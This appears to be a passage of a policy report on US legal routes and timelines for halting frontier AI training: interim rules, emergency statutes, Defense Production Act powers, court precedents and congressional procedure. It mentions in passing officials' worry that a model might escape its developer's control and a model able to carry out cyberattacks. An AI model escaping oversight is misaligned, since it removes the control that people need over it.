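Rules involving a military or foreign-affairs function of the United States are exempt from both the comment period and the 30-day wait. Mark and Scher think AI rules could qualify, but only three of the 116 interim rules GAO examined used this exemption, and one of those was about helping service members return to civilian life. Some appeals courts also require the agency to show that public comment would have clearly undesirable international consequences. An agency could argue that public debate would reveal to rival governments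 which AI capabilities worried American officials. That might sometimes persuade a judge, but a ban on civilian training inside the United States looks much more like domestic regulation, so a careful agency would also claim good cause.

### Drafting, review and publication

In 2021 the Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued an emergency rule on COVID-19 vaccination at large employers 57 days after President Biden announced the plan on 9 September. OSHA took 33 days to draft the rule and sent it to the White House on 12 October. The review took 20 days, ending on 1 November, and the rule appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, four days later.

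Drafting was the slowest stage even though OSHA was working quickly on a presidential priority, because an agency has to put its evidence and reasoning in writing. The rule and its explanation filled more than 150 pages. To halt AI training, an agency would have to define a training run, choose a computing threshold and decide whether fine-tuning counts. It would also have to explain each choice, because a court can strike down an arbitrary rule even if the agency had good cause to skip the comment period.

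The FAA can move much faster. Nine days after the Lion Air crash of October 2018, it issued an emergency airworthiness directive requiring 737 MAX operators to add instructions to the aircraft's flight manual. Such a directive is legally a rule. The FAA sent it directly to the operators, and it bound them when they received it, about a month before it appeared in the Federal Register. Federal law lets an agency enforce an unpublished rule against anyone who has actual notice of its terms.

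An agency new to AI would probably need something closer to OSHA's 57 days to issue an emergency rule. The FAA could move faster because it already had engineers who understood the aircraft, a standard format for directives and clear authority over airlines. Delivering the rule would take little time, since there are only a few frontier developers and an agency could email all of them in an afternoon.

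### What counts as an emergency

Judges read the good-cause exception narrowly. They are most willing to accept it when waiting would endanger lives, and they expect evidence of the danger in the agency's record. In 1995, for example, a federal appeals court let the FAA impose safety rules on helicopter tours in Hawaii without public comment after seven fatal accidents in nine months.

In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, cancelled a rule that the EPA had issued without public comment. The rule let Navistar, a truck maker, keep selling engines that exceeded a pollution limit if it paid a penalty on each one. The EPA skipped comment because Navistar was running out of the credits that had allowed it to sell those engines. Navistar's competitors sued. The judges reasoned that if one company's compliance costs were an emergency, agencies would have good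 cause to skip comment whenever a new regulation caused a manufacturer some economic hardship.

*Sorenson Communications v. FCC* (2014) concerned captioned telephones for people with hearing loss. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) restricted access to the service without taking comment because rising use was draining the fund that pays for it. The court found the payments a cause for concern but "hardly a crisis", and it required more than an unsupported assertion from the agency.

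An agency that halted training because experts generally fear advanced AI would probably lose for the same reason. It would have a much better case if it could point to a test result or an incident, connect that evidence to the training runs it wanted to stop, and explain what might go wrong during the months public comment would take.

*Jifry v. FAA* (2004), from the same court, is the most helpful precedent for the government. In January 2003 the FAA and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) issued rules, without public comment, that let the government revoke the certificates of foreign pilots whom the TSA considered security threats. Two Saudi pilots who lost their certificates argued that the government had already waited 16 months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so it could have waited a little longer for comment. The court disagreed because the extra delay could have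 left dangerous people with pilots' certificates.

Courts are usually less tolerant of delay. In 1989 an appeals court rejected an FAA claim of good cause after the agency had waited two years to issue its emergency rules. The Congressional Research Service notes that trial courts have rejected other claims after delays of six to eight months. If the agency saw no need to hurry, a judge will doubt that it had no time to give the public 30 days to comment. *Jifry* is hard to reconcile with these decisions, and the recency of the attacks probably influenced the court.

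If an agency based an AI rule mainly on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, its delay would reach six months in January 2027. A new incident or a more alarming test result would again strengthen its case for skipping public comment.

An agency could also claim good cause without an accident, by arguing that a published proposal would warn developers of a ban and give them months to finish their current runs. In the 1970s, courts accepted a similar argument for price controls on oil, because sellers could have raised their prices or held back supplies before the controls began. In 1992 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected that reasoning for gas pipelines, because construction projects take a long time to plan and the agency had no evidence that pipeline companies would rush to build.

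Training falls between the two. A developer couldn't build a data centre during a 60-day comment period, but it could move more chips to an existing run or finish the run early. The agency would want evidence that developers could do this, such as their training schedules.

An agency whose good-cause finding is weak can still protect its rule by taking comments on it, answering them and issuing a final version before a court strikes down the interim one. Once the final rule is in place, courts often dismiss challenges to the interim rule's procedure. The Supreme Court also held in *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020) that comments taken after an interim rule is issued can satisfy the law's requirements for the final rule.

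### Two vaccine rules with different results

OSHA issued its vaccine rule as an emergency temporary standard, using a separate power rather than good cause. It can issue such a standard if workers face a "grave danger" from a harmful substance or new hazard and the standard is necessary to protect them. The standard takes effect on publication and serves as a proposal for a permanent rule, which OSHA is supposed to complete within six months.

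According to the Supreme Court, OSHA had used this power only nine times before the pandemic. Companies or unions had challenged six of those standards in court, and only one survived in full.

The new standard covered about 84 million people at companies with at least 100 employees. Workers had to be vaccinated, or wear a mask and take a weekly test. On the same day, 5 November 2021, the Department of Health and Human Services published an interim final rule that required vaccination for about 10 million staff at hospitals and other facilities that take Medicare or Medicaid money. The department claimed good cause to skip public comment, citing an expected winter surge in infections.

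Challenges to an OSHA standard go straight to an appeals court. The appeals court in New Orleans suspended the workplace rule on 6 November 2021, a day after publication. Other challenges were pending around the country, so a lottery sent all of them to the appeals court in Cincinnati, which revived the rule on 17 December by two votes to one. OSHA said it would begin issuing penalties on 10 January 2022. On 13 January, the Supreme Court blocked the rule by six votes to three in *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA*.

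By late December, lower courts had also suspended the health-worker rule in about half the states. But on 13 January, the same day it blocked the workplace rule, the Supreme Court voted five to four in *Biden v. Missouri* to let the health-worker rule take effect everywhere.

Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority both times, and the outcomes differed because the statutes allowed different things. Congress had authorised OSHA to protect people from dangers at work. The majority thought a general vaccination rule went beyond workplace safety because people also faced COVID-19 at home, at school and everywhere else they gathered. It expected Congress to authorise such broad power clearly before an agency claimed it.

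The health department, in contrast, had the power to set conditions that protect patients at facilities that accept federal money, and it had long done so. The majority thought a rule to keep staff from infecting patients fit that power well. It also accepted that the department had good cause to skip public comment, and didn't consider the two months spent preparing the rule too long a delay. The four dissenters rejected both the department's authority and its claim of good cause.

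A general halt on AI training would be much more like the workplace rule, because it would affect a whole industry and rest on an old statute that an agency had never used that way. OSHA couldn't issue the halt, because a dangerous model usually threatens the public at large rather than data centre workers.

The health-worker case suggests that a condition on federal money might be more likely to survive in court, but AI developers don't depend on that money as hospitals do. Courts have also been less willing to uphold conditions on federal contracts. In December 2021, a judge in Georgia blocked a vaccination rule for federal contractors nationwide, even though it was part of the same September announcement as the health-worker rule.

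### The agency that comes closest

Commerce is probably the agency best placed to issue such a rule. It already has rules on advanced chips, and the export-control exemption that covered its June letter to Anthropic also lets it issue export rules without taking public comment or showing good cause. The closest it has come to a rule on training is the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which restricted exports of advanced chips and of some models' weights.

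According to the Federal Register's *Redesigned Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect on 13 January 2025, two days before it appeared in print. It controlled the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, so Commerce has already drafted a legal test based on the size of a training run. But the threshold only determined whether a developer needed a licence to send the weights abroad, not whether it could train the model. The rule also set security requirements for storing advanced AI technology, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

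The Diffusion Rule was also much slower than its effective date suggests. Companies had 120 days to comply, and a year for some provisions, according to BIS (2025). On 13 May, two days before the main deadline, the bureau began to rescind the rule under President Trump, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* (2025). It also told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule, so no one ever had to comply with it.

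The two vaccine rules also took effect on publication but gave employers at least a month to comply. A halt on AI training would need to require compliance on the day it took effect, or developers could keep training until the compliance date.

No court overturned the Diffusion Rule. Formally repealing a rule usually requires the same procedure as making one, but a new administration can stop enforcing it with a press release. A new president could stop enforcing an agency's emergency halt on training just as easily.

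Commerce might also be able to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for national defence. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that officials could, in theory, allocate scarce chips only to companies that met safety requirements, or order other companies to put different work ahead of frontier models. Officials haven't used the power to allocate materials since the Cold War, though during the pandemic they used the Act to increase production of supplies such as masks and ventilators.

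Mark and Scher argue that the Act exists to secure supplies, not to restrict a technology. The institute finds a similar objection weak, but it was discussing a 2023 requirement that developers report to the government, which is a much smaller demand than a halt. A court would probably agree with Mark and Scher about a halt, given the workplace vaccine decision.

Congress could use a single law to give an agency clear authority over AI and let it issue rules faster. Mark and Scher want Congress to do both, exempting the agency from the usual public comment, White House review and paperwork requirements. In March 2020, Congress created a loan programme for small businesses and told the Small Business Administration to write the rules without prior comment. The agency released its first rule six days after the law was signed.

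## How quickly could a president stop training by declaring an emergency?

A president can sign an emergency order in an evening, far faster than an agency can write a rule. Harry Truman took over most of the country's steel mills that way in April 1952. In February 2025 Donald Trump began collecting tariffs on Chinese goods three days after signing an emergency order.

The order would need statutory authority, but no emergency statute clearly lets a president stop an American company from training a model in the United States. The Defense Production Act comes closest, and its main powers don't require a declared emergency. Even with a weak legal basis, an order could remain in effect for some time. The steel seizure lasted 55 days, and the tariffs lasted more than a year.

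### What a declaration does

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president signs a declaration, sends it to Congress immediately and publishes it in the Federal Register. The Act doesn't define an emergency, and judges rarely question a president's finding that one exists.

Declaring an emergency lets the president use emergency powers that Congress has already written into law, but it creates no general power to deal with the danger. Those powers are in more than 100 statutory provisions, on subjects such as military construction, public health and trade. The president must name the provisions he intends to use, either in the declaration or in a later executive order. If none of them covers AI training, declaring an emergency over it has almost no legal effect.

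Sometimes the president can use an existing emergency instead of declaring a new one. Emergencies lapse after a year unless the president renews them, but presidents routinely do, and one concerning Iran has been in effect since 1979. The Institute for Law & AI notes that part of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on an emergency over foreign cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in April 2015.

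Congress can end an emergency by passing a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In March 2019, Trump vetoed a resolution to end the emergency he had declared at the Mexican border, and Congress failed to override him. A developer that wanted an emergency halt lifted would therefore do better to go to court.

### A foreign threat and foreign property

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) was the only or main statute used in 65 of 71 declared emergencies, according to a count that the Institute for Law & AI cites. Most American economic sanctions also rest on it.

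The president could act quickly under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). The Treasury can freeze an organisation's property without warning, and banks and business partners must comply immediately. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. The Act's wording also suits a halt well, because it lets the president "prevent or prohibit" the use of property, and training a model is a use of chips.

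But IEEPA would be hard to use against a domestic training run. It requires that the threat come wholly or substantially from outside the United States and that a foreign country or foreign national have an interest in the property.

The president could try to meet the threat condition by arguing that foreign spies might steal the model or that foreign hackers might use it. This would be more convincing if intelligence agencies had evidence of a plot. If officials were mainly worried that the model might escape its developer's control, the threat would come from a data centre in the United States, and the argument about foreign spies or hackers would look like an excuse.

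The property condition is open to argument because foreign investors hold shares in several frontier developers. SoftBank, a Japanese company, is a major investor in OpenAI. A shareholder doesn't own the company's chips, so an investment alone may not meet the condition. A foreign company that owns the data centre, leases out the chips or has a claim on them as security for a loan would have a more direct interest.

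Courts have read "interest" broadly. In December 2001 the Treasury froze the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, an Islamic charity in Illinois, while it investigated suspected links to terrorism. The charity argued that its property was American because it was an American corporation. A federal appeals court rejected this about a year later because the charity held the money for the benefit of people abroad. The government can therefore use IEEPA to freeze an American organisation's assets overnight, and the freeze can survive a legal challenge. The case is a less useful precedent for acting against a developer that trains a model for its own business, since no foreigner benefits as directly from that property.

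IEEPA also doesn't let the president restrict personal communications or the import or export of "information or informational materials". Lawyers disagree about whether model weights count as informational materials. Trump ordered a ban on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, on 6 August 2020. A judge in Washington, DC, blocked the ban on new downloads on 27 September, hours before it would have started, finding that it probably restricted informational materials and personal communications. A developer could use the same argument against an order that cut off its foreign users. The argument would help less against an order to stop training, which involves no import or export.

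The Act is much better suited to stopping a foreign company that trains on rented American chips. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities and report transactions that could let them train a model useful for cyberattacks. The proposal relied on the cyber emergency declared in 2015. A president could use the same emergency to prohibit such a transaction without waiting for Congress to extend export controls to cloud access.

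The government is more likely to use IEEPA as leverage over an American developer. The Institute for Law & AI suggests the government could require a developer to pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad. The developer could keep training but might lose its foreign revenue, much as Anthropic did in June under the export-control letter. Ball and Frazier think courts would probably not let the government use IEEPA to mandate reviews of American companies' models.

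### Buying up the computing power

The Defense Production Act gives the president two main ways to direct industry. He can require companies to fill government contracts before other orders, and he can allocate materials, services and facilities. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, describes the first power as well established and regularly used, including for software, and the second as largely untested.

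To give a contract priority, an official attaches a rating to it, making it what the Commerce Department calls a rated order. The supplier must fill a rated order ahead of unrated work, and in an emergency may have as little as six hours to accept or reject it. The Act also protects suppliers from liability to customers whose orders they delay or fail to fill as a result.

The government could try to stop a training run by placing a rated order for the computing capacity the run is using. It might say it needed the chips to find and patch vulnerabilities in federal software. If the cloud provider had no spare capacity, it would have to take chips from the developer.

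The order would probably have to go to the cloud provider rather than the developer. By default, Commerce's rules let a company refuse a rated order for a service it doesn't perform. OpenAI or Anthropic could say that it sells access to models and has never rented out its training cluster. A developer that owned all its chips might therefore be able to avoid the order.

This would also be an expensive and clumsy way to halt a run. The government would have to pay for the capacity and have a real use for it, because a judge who learned that an agency had rented 100,000 chips and left them idle would suspect a pretext. A rated order can take away the capacity a developer is using, but it doesn't order the developer to stop training, so the developer could move its checkpoint to another provider unless the government bought up that capacity too.

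### Allocating chips away from a developer

The allocation power looks more promising as written, because it lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary or appropriate for national defence. Commerce's regulations allow for a "directive" that requires a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or prohibits it from using particular materials or facilities. A directive that barred a developer from using a data centre for training would be a binding order to stop training there.

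The closest precedent dates from November 1951, during the Korean War, when the agency that administered the Act banned the manufacture of colour television sets for general sale. CBS, whose technology the ban affected most, complied without contesting it, and the government lifted the ban in March 1953. So the Act has stopped an American industry from making a new technology for about 16 months, but no court tested the order, and its stated purpose was to save scarce materials for the war.

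A halt on safety grounds would have the opposite purpose. Section 101(b) of the Act forbids the president to control the general distribution of a material in the marketplace unless he finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without seriously disrupting the civilian market.

Advanced AI chips might well satisfy the first requirement. The second is harder to meet, because officials who want the chips to stop running have no defence need for them. They could meet it by giving the chips to someone else, such as the military or a national laboratory, but that could simply move the danger from one developer to another.

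The government might reply that section 101(b) doesn't apply because a directive to one developer doesn't control "general distribution", which is a fair reading of the words. But Commerce's rules reserve allocation for when rated orders can't secure enough supply or would disrupt the economy too badly. They also require the department to spread the burden equitably among suppliers. A directive that singled out one company because its model was dangerous would be hard to fit within those rules, though Commerce could amend them.

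The broad definition of "national defence" helps the government more. Congress has repeatedly widened it, and official guidance lets agencies use both powers to prevent or respond to terrorism, cyberattacks, pandemics and catastrophic disasters. A half-trained model that could carry out serious cyberattacks would fall within the subjects the Act covers, but Mark and Scher's objection that the Act exists to secure supplies would still apply.

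An allocation order can take effect within days. The Institute for Law & AI finds no use of the allocation power since the Cold War, but Rozenshtein counts orders under both Trump and Biden that redirected medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. On 3 April 2020, Trump told the Federal Emergency Management Agency to keep scarce masks and gloves in the country. The agency's rule took effect four days later and let officials hold shipments at the border. That order responded to an obvious shortage, and the goods went to American hospitals.

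A developer that disobeyed an order under the Act could be fined up to $10,000, and its executives could be imprisoned for up to a year. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but few executives would risk prison. The government can also ask a court for an injunction against a violation, and a developer that defied the injunction would risk being held in contempt.

### How officials have used the Act on AI

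Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the most capable models to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, the security of their weights and the results of safety tests. Commerce said it had begun to require the reports by 29 January 2024, 91 days after the order.

The legal basis was apparently section 705, which lets the government collect information by regulation, subpoena or other means. Commerce had mostly used it for one-off surveys of defence-related industries, and had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. Republican officials and some technology groups called the new requirement an overreach, but no court ruled on it before Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

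Section 705 could still help a president considering a halt. A subpoena for training logs and test results would be much easier to defend than an order to stop training, and would provide the evidence such an order needs. Ball and Frazier read the section more narrowly, as a way to check the nation's industrial readiness.

The February 2026 threat to Anthropic was meant to obtain the company's technology, not to halt training. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On Tuesday 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's Dario Amodei and gave the company until Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide its technology anyway.

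Rozenshtein separates two demands that Hegseth could have made. If the Pentagon wanted the existing model without the contractual restrictions, it could argue that it was only changing the terms of sale, and the broad wording of the allocation power would support that argument. If it wanted Anthropic to retrain the model without its safeguards, it would be asking for a new product, and it's unclear whether the Act allows that.

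In both demands, the government wants something from the company. An order to stop training wouldn't require the company to supply a product, so the arguments that might have worked for Hegseth apply less well. The strongest remaining argument relies on the word "conditions". The government could allocate computing power to a developer on condition that it didn't start a training run above a certain size. But the government would first have to establish its right to allocate that computing power.

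The Pentagon never carried out the threat and instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein expected that if the Pentagon issued an order, Anthropic would comply under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and ask for a temporary restraining order. He also thought a credible threat could change the company's behaviour without a court ruling. A threat to halt training could probably do the same, although Anthropic held out past a three-day deadline in this case.

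### Whether the Act is still in force

Congress has to keep renewing the Defense Production Act. It was due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft from August, moved that date to 11 December, and the spending law that Trump signed in early September did extend defence-production powers, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). (National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) gives the date of signature as 2 September. The Trucker gives 3 September.)

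The Act was in use after September. On 22 October Trump invoked it to offer financial incentives for oil production and refining, as The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reported. The administration planned to spend $150 million to raise fuel output, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*. Like most uses of the Act, these were meant to increase production.

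CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported on 30 November that lawmakers had not agreed on a plan for after 11 December, although another temporary spending law seemed inevitable. The White House had suggested one that ran to 31 March. Congress would probably extend the Defense Production Act in such a law, but the extension would not be automatic. Without an extension, the Act's priority and allocation powers would lapse, and a president could not use them for a new order until Congress revived them.

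### Closing a "device" under the Communications Act

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. § 606) is the only one of these laws that expressly lets a president shut down equipment. After proclaiming a war or national emergency, the president can close certain radio stations and electronic devices, remove their equipment, or let the government use them. The owner is entitled to compensation.

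The devices must be capable of emitting electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and be suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles. AI chips run at frequencies in that range and inevitably emit some radiation, so the first half of the definition arguably covers a data centre. The second half is there because, when Congress added the wording in 1951, the military feared that Soviet bombers could find American cities by following radio signals.

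The Institute for Law & AI thinks the Act's definition could arguably include most computers used for AI, especially if the AI systems on them could help with navigation, but it considers the power unlikely to be used. Ball and Frazier dismiss the Act in a sentence. A judge would probably read "navigational aid" to mean equipment that sends out a signal someone can navigate by, which chips training a language model don't do.

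No president seems to have used the 1951 version. Franklin Roosevelt used the original in December 1941, days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, to take control of radio stations and close some of them. He acted quickly, but he was using the section on radio, the technology Congress had written it for.

A neighbouring provision covers wire communication and applies only when the president proclaims a state or threat of war. The United States has been fighting Iran since the end of February 2026, so a president could probably make that proclamation. He could then close a "facility or station for wire communication", which might include a data centre's internet connection. Cutting the connection could keep a model from reaching outside systems, but a training run inside the building could continue unless a court accepted that the cables between the chips were also such a facility.

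### The steel seizure of 1952

Truman's seizure of the steel mills is the classic case of a president acting without a statute. Steelworkers planned to strike on 9 April 1952, during the Korean War. On the evening of 8 April, Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's mills and keep them running. The order cited the national emergency he had declared in December 1950.

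The companies' lawyers went to a judge's home that night. Another judge heard them the next day and refused a temporary restraining order, partly because the companies could sue for damages later. On 29 April a third judge, David Pine, granted a preliminary injunction. A government lawyer had hurt the government's case by telling Pine that only elections and impeachment limited the president's power in an emergency.

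The court of appeals suspended Pine's order the next day, so the government kept the mills. The Supreme Court then took the case before the appeals court decided it. On 2 June it ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and found it in neither. Congress had already considered letting the government seize businesses in labour disputes and had rejected the idea. The Defense Production Act allowed some seizures of property at the time, but the government told the Court that the Act's procedure was much too cumbersome and slow for the crisis. Those provisions lapsed in 1953.

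Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has influenced later courts more than Black's. Jackson thought a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action and weakest when Congress has opposed it, with an uncertain zone between. A halt to AI training that rested only on the president's own authority would fall at best in the uncertain zone. A judge could place it in the weakest category, because Congress has required licences in many dangerous industries but never for AI.

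### The emergency tariffs of 2025

Trump, unlike Truman, cited a statute. On 1 February 2025 he used IEEPA to order tariffs on goods from Canada, Mexico and China, citing illegal drugs and migration. On 2 April he used it again to order tariffs on most of the world, citing trade deficits. No president had used the Act for tariffs before. The word "tariff" doesn't appear in it, so the administration relied on the president's power under it to "regulate" imports.

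On 28 May the Court of International Trade, a specialised federal court, ruled the tariffs unlawful. A higher court suspended that ruling the next day and later extended the suspension until the appeal was decided. On 29 August the higher court agreed that the tariffs were unlawful, but left them in place while the government appealed to the Supreme Court.

In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA doesn't authorise tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts and two other justices relied partly on the major questions doctrine. The other three justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

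| Stage | Steel seizure | Emergency tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| First court ruling against the president | Day 21 | Day 116 |
| Higher court suspends that ruling | Day 22 | Day 117 |
| Decision by the court of appeals | None | Day 209 |
| Supreme Court hears the case | Day 34 | Day 277 |
| Supreme Court ends the measure | Day 55 | Day 384 |

The day counts for the tariffs start from the first order, on 1 February 2025. If they started from the worldwide tariffs of 2 April, the first defeat would fall on day 56 and the last on day 324.

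### Why one lasted weeks and the other a year

Both presidents lost in a trial court fairly early, but their measures stayed in force because a higher court suspended each ruling within a day. Most of the difference in how long the cases took came after that. The Supreme Court heard the steel case 13 days after Pine's decision. In June 2025, two toy companies asked it to hear the tariff case on an expedited schedule before the appeals court had ruled, and it refused to expedite the request.

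The strike explains a lot of that. The country was at war, steelworkers had already walked out briefly after Pine's ruling, and the government said that any interruption in steel production would endanger soldiers. Both sides needed to know at once who controlled the mills. Tariffs cost importers a lot, but the government could refund the money if it lost in court. Judges also worried about disrupting ongoing trade negotiations.

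The legal question was also simpler in 1952. Truman's lawyers claimed no statutory authority, so the Court had little text to interpret. The tariffs relied on IEEPA, a broad statute, and an appeals court had upheld a similar tariff by President Nixon under the law that preceded it. Courts took longer to decide whether "regulate" includes taxing imports. The steel companies had also sued within hours, while the first business lawsuits over the tariffs came in April, two months after the first order.

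A president who halted AI training just by declaring an emergency would be in the same position as Truman when he seized the steel mills in 1952, and could lose in court within weeks. If the president instead cited the allocation power in the Defense Production Act, the case would be much less clear-cut, and the halt could plausibly last for several months, which might be longer than the training run had left.

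A developer may find it easier than the importers to persuade a judge to suspend the order early in the case, because a lost lead over competitors can't be refunded. The government would answer that a dangerous model could also do irreversible damage. Appeals courts suspended the rulings against the president early on in both cases, which suggests that they give a president's claim of emergency considerable weight.

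The tariff ruling leaves some room for a halt. The Court held that IEEPA's power to regulate imports doesn't include a power to tax them, but the Act expressly includes a power to prohibit. The legality of a halt would therefore depend mainly on whether there was a foreign threat and a foreign property interest. The ruling is less encouraging for a president in another respect, because three justices in the majority wanted clear authorisation from Congress even in an emergency involving foreign trade, where presidents usually get more freedom than they do at home.

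On the day Trump lost in court, he ordered a new worldwide tariff under a trade law that allows one for 150 days. A president who lost a case over AI training would have fewer alternatives, because the other statutes are no better suited to stopping it.

### The accord and the new official

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

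The accord therefore can't produce a binding stop, though it might have a small indirect effect. If a company falsely told customers that an outside auditor was checking its controls, the Federal Trade Commission could sue it for deception. Such a case would take months and would concern the false statement rather than the training.

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). The appointment gives Clayton no new power over private companies, because a president can't create authority over developers by appointing someone. Clayton's existing job is to coordinate the intelligence agencies.

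Trump could, however, delegate some of his existing powers to Clayton. Federal law lets a president delegate statutory functions to the head of an agency or to another official whose post requires Senate confirmation. If Trump delegated his Defense Production Act powers, Clayton could sign orders himself. That might save a few hours, but his orders would have the same legal weaknesses as the president's.

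A president who wanted the companies to stop together could also use section 708 of the same Act, which doesn't lapse with the rest of it. Section 708 lets the government approve voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and gives the participants a legal defence against antitrust claims. The Institute for Law & AI suggests using it for an agreed pause or a limit on how fast training runs grow. This would remove a legal risk that discourages developers from coordinating, but a company that refused to join could continue training.

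## How quickly could a legislature pass a halt?

None of the laws a president could cite clearly covers AI training, but Congress could write one that does. It has passed emergency legislation in a single day. It could probably pass a halt in a week or two if a disaster had just happened, a bill was already drafted and the president was willing to sign it.

Without those conditions, Congress could easily take a year to pass a halt, or fail to pass one. California and New York each needed about nine months to pass their frontier AI laws, which only require safety plans and incident reports.

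### Four fast laws

| Law | Request | Signature | Days | Main provisions took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Banking Act | 9 March 1933 | 9 March 1933 | Under 1 | At once |
| Law averting a rail strike | 28 November 2022 | 2 December 2022 | 4 | At once |
| Bank rescue (Emergency Economic Stabilization Act) | 20 September 2008 | 3 October 2008 | 13 | At once |
| TikTok law (Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act) | 5 March 2024 | 24 April 2024 | 50 | 19 January 2025, 270 days after signature |

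The count starts with the president's or the Treasury's request for the law or, for TikTok, with the bill's introduction. The danger signal came earlier in every case, so the full time from signal to binding law was longer. Lehman Brothers failed five days before the Treasury sent Congress its rescue plan, and American officials had been investigating TikTok's Chinese owner since 2019.

Franklin Roosevelt took office on 4 March 1933, during a run on the banks. Treasury staff had already drafted the banking bill under his predecessor, according to Federal Reserve History's *Emergency Banking Act of 1933*. HeinOnline's *A New Deal on Banking Reform* (2023) recounts that Roosevelt was still correcting the bill at noon on 9 March, which left no time to print copies, so members of Congress voted without reading it. The House approved it in under two hours on a voice vote, the Senate passed it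 73 to 7, and Roosevelt signed it at 8:30 that evening, according to Financial History (2023).

Congress passed the rail law quickly because it had little to write. Railways and unions had negotiated a contract in September 2022, but some unions had rejected it, and a strike could have begun on 9 December. Congress imposed that contract and voted separately on adding paid sick leave, so the sick leave proposal's failure in the Senate didn't delay the law.

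The 2008 bank rescue was delayed when leaders called a vote before they had enough support. The Treasury's three-page first draft would have let it spend $700 billion with almost no oversight. Congress added conditions, but the House still rejected the bill on 29 September by 228 votes to 205, and share prices fell sharply that afternoon. Two days later the Senate passed a longer version with tax breaks and higher deposit insurance, and enough House members changed their votes to pass it on 3 October.

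No crisis prompted the TikTok bill. Its sponsors had worked on the text with the Justice Department before introducing it, and the House passed it eight days after introduction. It then stalled in the Senate until House leaders attached a revised version to an aid package for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan that most senators badly wanted to pass.

A halt on AI training would lack much of this help. Everyone knew that the banks were shut and when the trains would stop, but only the developer knows when a training run will finish. There is also no agreed text for a halt. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their plan to pause advanced AI on 3 September 2026 and introduced the Senate bill 20 days later, so turning the plan into a bill took longer than the whole bank rescue.

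In November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to prepare for the next incident. When an AI system fails, the caucus plans to quickly find out why and advise Congress on a response, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

### Acting first and asking Congress afterwards

President Roosevelt closed all US banks on 6 March 1933 without waiting for Congress. He relied on a First World War law on trading with the enemy, which was a doubtful basis for dealing with a domestic bank run. Congress approved the closure retroactively three days later in the Emergency Banking Act.

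A president could immediately sign an emergency order halting a dangerous training run, even on a weak legal basis, and ask Congress to ratify it before a court struck it down. The Supreme Court has long accepted that Congress can ratify an official's action after the fact. Truman held the steel mills for 21 days before a judge first ruled against him, so Congress might have about three weeks, though a judge could move faster.

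This is probably the quickest way to get a lasting halt. Its main legal limit is that Congress can't make past conduct a crime, so a developer that ignored the order before Congress ratified it might escape prosecution for that period. This approach also requires a president who wants the halt, and Trump has called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

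### How one senator can cost a week

In the House, the majority's leaders control the schedule and can bring a bill to a vote within a day or two. If two-thirds of the members support it, they can suspend the rules, which limits debate to 40 minutes and bars floor amendments. The House first passed the TikTok bill this way.

The Senate can be even faster, but only if everyone cooperates. A leader asks for unanimous consent to skip the usual steps, and if no senator objects, the Senate can pass a bill in minutes. If one senator does object, the leader has to use cloture, a procedure for ending debate:

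1. Sixteen senators sign a motion to end debate on whether to take up the bill.
2. The Senate lets a full day pass and then votes on the motion, which needs 60 of the 100 senators.
3. If the motion succeeds, opponents can use up to 30 more hours.
4. The Senate takes up the bill and can have to repeat the whole process before the final vote.

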